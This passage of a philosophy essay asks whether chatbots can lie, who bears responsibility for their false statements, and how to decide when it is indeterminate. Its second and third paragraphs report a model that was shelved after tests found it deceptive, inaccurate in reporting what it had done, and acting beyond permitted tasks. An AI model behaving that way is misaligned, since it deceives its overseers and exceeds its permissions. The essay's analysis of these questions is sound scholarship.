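If nearly everyone is willing to call some machines liars, we have reason to doubt a definition of "lie" that rules out lying machines from the start. Their willingness is a weaker reason to think that Omar's chatbot lied. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* distinguishes between crediting a machine with a mind literally and doing so playfully, as we do with characters in a film, and notes that people may be unsure which they are doing. For example, a driver who ends up in a field may say that her satnav lied to her. A short story can also make it seem obvious what a robot knows, but nothing makes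 that obvious about the chatbot.

A recent case shows that the choice of word can matter. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, had sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Gangwar (2026) used "lied" in the headline, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, while Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as "less reliable when explaining what it had actually done".

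"Less reliable" and "lied" aren't equivalent descriptions. A model might give a false report because it has lost track of a long task, or its activations might correctly represent what it did even though its report is false. "Less reliable" fits both cases, but "lied" fits only the second, and only if the model's representations are beliefs and its report is an assertion. Researchers can try to find out which happened without settling whether the model has beliefs, and this is useful because better record-keeping might fix the first problem but not the second. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and to use training that rewards the correct behaviour. It didn't need a view on whether the model believes anything to decide against releasing it.

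### Who is responsible?

The shop's policy entitles Omar to a refund whether the chatbot lied, made an honest mistake or didn't understand what it was saying. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea.

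How much blame the people involved deserve depends on what *they* knew and did. If a manager told the chatbot to deny that refunds exist, she set out to deceive customers, and nobody doubts that she has beliefs. If she only told it to keep refunds to a minimum, she may not have meant to deceive anyone, but she was careless if she never checked what it said. The developer may be partly responsible too, if it knew that such instructions could lead its model to say false things. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest, the scores of two small Llama 2 models improved by 12.2 and 8.8 per cent. A shop that hasn't tried this has less of an excuse, although it doesn't fully solve the problem. And if a customer gets the chatbot to write a false receipt and uses it to claim a refund, he is the one who commits the fraud.

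Philip Nickel argues that responsibility for what machines say always belongs to people or companies, or to nobody. He compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but her father is responsible for the request. The comparison fits a shop that lets a chatbot speak for it, but it fits less well when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about the kings of Sweden, because nobody sent that chatbot to say anything in particular.

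Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that treating chatbots as representatives of somebody else leaves a gap in responsibility. When a person tells you something, she in particular becomes answerable to you for it. Löhr argues that this responsibility seems to fit the chatbot best, so either chatbots don't really speak or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility. There may well be such a gap, but it need not include responsibility for harm. The company that made Omar's kettle is responsible if the kettle gives him an electric shock, though the company never told him anything. In the same way, the makers of a chatbot can be responsible for the harm its words do even if the words aren't theirs.

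Even if the chatbot clearly had beliefs, that wouldn't be enough to make it responsible. A four-year-old who denies eating the biscuits clearly has beliefs and may well be lying, but we don't hold her responsible as we would an adult. If Butlin and Viebahn are right about sanctions, we couldn't punish the chatbot unless something could be bad for it. So blaming the chatbot would be premature even if we knew it had beliefs, but we can blame the shop without knowing whether the chatbot has any.

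### Rights, duties and small differences

Suppose a society gave rights and duties only to machines with beliefs. In a long series of slightly different chatbots, one version might then have rights that the version before it lacked, although nobody could tell the two apart. In *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975), Wright argues that it would be irrational and unfair to base large differences in rights and duties on tiny differences between people. He thinks this is one reason words like "child" and "adult" don't have sharp boundaries. We use them to decide how to treat people, and a day's growth can't justify treating someone very differently.

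The law draws such lines anyway. In many countries a person becomes an adult at 18 and can sign a contract that she couldn't have signed the day before, though nobody thinks she grew up overnight. The rule is useful because a birthday is easy to check, everyone knows the age in advance, and officials can't decide each case as they please. It is also less unfair than it looks, because a 17-year-old only has to wait.

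A stipulated line for belief would lack some of the advantages of a legal age limit. A chatbot that fell just short wouldn't cross the line by getting older, and no date or number is as good a guide to belief as age is to maturity. For most purposes, it would be better to draw the line at something we can observe. For example, a law could fine a shop if its chatbot misstates the refund policy in more than 10 in every 10,000 conversations. That number is arbitrary too, but we wouldn't be using it to mark the point where belief begins.

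Lawmakers can also make less depend on exactly where the line falls. If the shop pays a single £100,000 fine for more than ten false statements, the eleventh costs it £100,000 and the tenth costs nothing. If it pays £1,000 for each false statement, the eleventh costs the same as the tenth. The law similarly divides the change from child to adult into stages. In England, a child can be guilty of a crime at 10 but can't vote until 18. Some rights are harder to divide, however. If it were wrong to delete a believer, we couldn't partly respect that right by deleting only part of the chatbot.

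### Deciding when nothing settles it

A few decisions may depend directly on whether a borderline system lied. Suppose the shop's manager thinks it would be seriously wrong to go on using something that lies to customers, and much less bad to use something that merely gets things wrong. She can keep the chatbot, withdraw it, or keep it and pay staff to check its answers. These numbers represent how bad she thinks each outcome would be:

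| | If it lied | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 100 | 0 |
| Withdraw it | 40 | 40 |
| Keep it and check its answers | 50 | 5 |

If she thinks there is a fact about whether the chatbot lied, and that the two possibilities are equally likely, she can compare the averages, which are 50 for keeping it, 40 for withdrawing it and 27.5 for having staff check its answers. She should choose the last option because it has the lowest average.

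J. R. G. Williams argues in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) that the manager should reason differently if it is indeterminate whether the chatbot lied than if she is merely uncertain. She has to settle the matter arbitrarily and then act on that. Withdrawing the chatbot is best if she treats it as having lied, and keeping it is best if she treats it as not having lied. Checking its answers isn't best in either case, so it is no longer the rational compromise it was when she was uncertain.

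That is hard to accept, because checking still seems sensible. It may seem so because a real manager would hardly ever be sure that the case was indeterminate. She might be unsure whether the chatbot clearly has beliefs, clearly has none, or is borderline, and compromise is a reasonable response to that uncertainty. An epistemicist would go further and say that every borderline case is a case of uncertainty, so the manager can compare averages in the usual way.

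Williams adds that an arbitrary choice, once made, should constrain later ones. This seems right even if he is wrong about compromises. If the shop complains to the developer that the developer supplied a liar, the shop can't also tell Omar that a chatbot is only a tool and so can't have lied to him.
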